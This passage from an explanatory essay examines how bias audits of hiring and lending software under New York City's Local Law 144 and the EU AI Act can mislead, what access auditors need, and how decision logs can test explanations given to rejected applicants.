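On this assumption, 70% of the ratios for which Gerchick and colleagues had the necessary data could have been below 0.8. They accept that the assumption is extreme. When they instead spread the missing applicants across groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%.

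An audit can also be accurate but measure the wrong thing. For software that gives scores, the law requires auditors to compare the share of each group that scores above the median, but employers often interview far fewer than half of applicants. In this invented example, 200 men and 200 women apply.

| | Men | Women | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the median score | 104 (52%) | 96 (48%) | 0.92 |
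| Among the 40 invited to interview | 28 (14%) | 12 (6%) | 0.43 |

The published audit would show 0.92. An applicant would have no way of knowing that women were less than half as likely as men to get an interview.

The rules allow audits to use test data instead of real applicants' data when there is too little historical data, and 16% of the reports did so. At least one auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores will usually show little bias, whatever the software does. Employers may also rely on data pooled from other companies, so an employer's audit might contain none of its own decisions.

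*What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), by Galdon Clavell and González Sendino of the auditing firm Eticas, raises similar concerns about data, metrics and the groups covered. Their firm developed software for complying with the law, so they have a commercial interest in audits, but their criticism agrees with that of Gerchick and colleagues, who work at universities and the American Civil Liberties Union.

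### A regulator that found one problem

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law and has relied mainly on complaints. A DCWP spokesperson told Columbia News Service that the city had not received any. The New York State Comptroller audited DCWP's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and judged its enforcement "ineffective".

The Comptroller's staff made test complaints to the city's 311 helpline, and 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer that had allegedly broken the law. The lack of complaints was therefore poor evidence that employers were complying.

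DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, in matters such as audit quality and auditor independence. DLA Piper reports that DCWP neither used its formal workbook for such reviews nor consulted the city's technology office, though it could have done both. Some of the 17 may turn out to be lawful, but the gap is a warning that authorities with the right to read the AI Act's files may not read them carefully.

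DCWP replied that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it lacked resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to handle complaints better and review audits more closely. But Timko and Schmidt, whose firm carries out these audits, write that DCWP declined to set up a process for finding violations without complaints or to study why it received so few. The biggest weakness remains because DCWP waits for complaints before looking for missing notices. Candidates who never get a notice don't know that software screened them, so they have no reason to complain.

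The agency may have become more active since then. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, describes more staff, a new research and analytics division, and a commissioner, Sam Levine, with a record of aggressive enforcement at the FTC. It lists algorithmic decision-making among the agency's priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. This is evidence that the agency has more capacity, but it doesn't yet show that audits have improved. In 2025, Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under Local Law 144, and the Comptroller described such actions as rare.

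### What auditors need to see

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that Local Law 144 requires an independent audit but leaves the auditor to work out how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Most employers lease their software. According to *Null Compliance*, neither the employer nor its auditor typically has direct access to the vendor's training data and the system's inner workings. Gerchick and colleagues cite research in which audit providers said they had difficulty getting the data they needed.

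The next table applies different levels of access to the employer that interviewed 30% of men and 20% of women. Each row adds to the one before.

| The auditor gets | She can establish | She still cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| The published summary | The ratio the employer reports | Whether the calculation is right |
| Permission to query the software | That a career gap lowers the score | How many real applicants had gaps |
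| Applicants' records and results | That the ratio is 0.67, and that it rises without the penalty for gaps | Why the software penalises gaps |
| The model, its training data and its design file | Whether it learned the penalty from past hiring decisions | What recruiters did with the scores |
| Logs of recruiters' actions | Whether they ever overruled the software | Whether the rejected women would have done the job well |

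Query access is enough to test one applicant's explanation, but not to measure discrimination, because the auditor doesn't know who applied. Applicants' records are probably the most important addition for that purpose, and also the most sensitive. To calculate the impact ratio, somebody has to hold data on applicants' race and sex, which many prefer not to give. An independent auditor bound to secrecy seems better suited to hold that data than the recruiter who chooses among the applicants.

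### Auditing what people were told

Local Law 144 does not require auditors to check what employers tell individual applicants. An employer could therefore publish an accurate impact ratio and still give rejected applicants false reasons. Auditors could test these reasons by comparing them with what the system did.

The Vienna court did something like this for CK when it found signs that the credit agency's account was false. But the litigation took years and did not show how many other people had received a false account.

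An auditor could instead draw 300 refusal letters at random and compare each with the saved decision, checking whether the system used the data the letter mentions, whether changing that data has the effect the letter describes, and whether the letter left out a factor with a much larger effect. If all 300 letters pass, the share of faulty letters is probably below 1%. If 15 fail, the share is probably between 3% and 8%. For a lender that refuses 50,000 people a year, a 5% share would mean that about 2,500 of them received a faulty explanation.

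An auditor can also find choices in a batch of letters that wouldn't be visible in a single one. For example, a lender may compare young applicants with other young people and everyone else with all applicants, so its letters seldom tell young people that their short credit history counted against them. Each letter could be defensible on its own, but an auditor who sorted them by age would notice the pattern.

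### Using complaints to choose what to audit

Random samples are good for estimating how common a problem is but poor for finding rare problems. Suppose a lender refuses 20,000 people, 100 of them because one phone company keeps reporting bills under the wrong names. An auditor who checks 200 random refusals would find, on average, one of these cases, and may not recognise it as part of a pattern.

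Now suppose six of the refused applicants complain, and all six name the same operator. The auditor finds that 400 of the refused files contain an unpaid bill from that operator. Checking 200 of those files should uncover about 50 of the errors for the same work, and the lender can then correct the rest. Only the applicants could have supplied this lead, because the bills looked genuine in the lender's records.

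The auditor should still keep a random sample alongside the complaints. Otherwise she will mostly investigate problems that people can notice, and the women rejected for career gaps would probably never complain of discrimination.

### Checking an answer against the log

A reviewer can use logs to settle some disputes about an explanation quickly. The woman who was refused a loan because of a stranger's phone bill might show the reviewer three statements from the lender's chatbot.

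| Statement | What the reviewer finds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "You have not lived at your address long enough." | The model version in the log has no such input | False |
| "An employee considered your application." | The refusal went out two seconds after the score, and nobody had opened the file | False |
| "Without the unpaid bill, you would have been approved." | The same version gives 620 points without the bill | True |

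The second check would have been useful in the Uber cases, where the court had to decide whether employees in Kraków had really reviewed the drivers' files. Logs from many cases would be even more informative, because they would show if, for example, an employee had confirmed 300 deactivations in an hour, an average of 12 seconds each.

The AI Act does not guarantee that logs will be good enough for this. Article 12 requires systems to record events that help identify risks and monitor how the system works, but it sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. An employer's log might record that the software ran at 9:14 but not the applicant's data or score. The Act generally requires logs to be kept for at least six months, so an employer may have deleted them if an applicant takes a year to bring a claim. For decisions that people can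 contest, organisations should also log any human action and keep the whole record until the deadline for a challenge has passed.

Even a complete log only records what the lender's system did with the data it had. It would list the €300 phone bill as the woman's, and a reviewer who checked the chatbot's third statement against the log would correctly mark the statement as true. To discover that the refusal was wrong, the reviewer would also have to read the letter from the phone operator.
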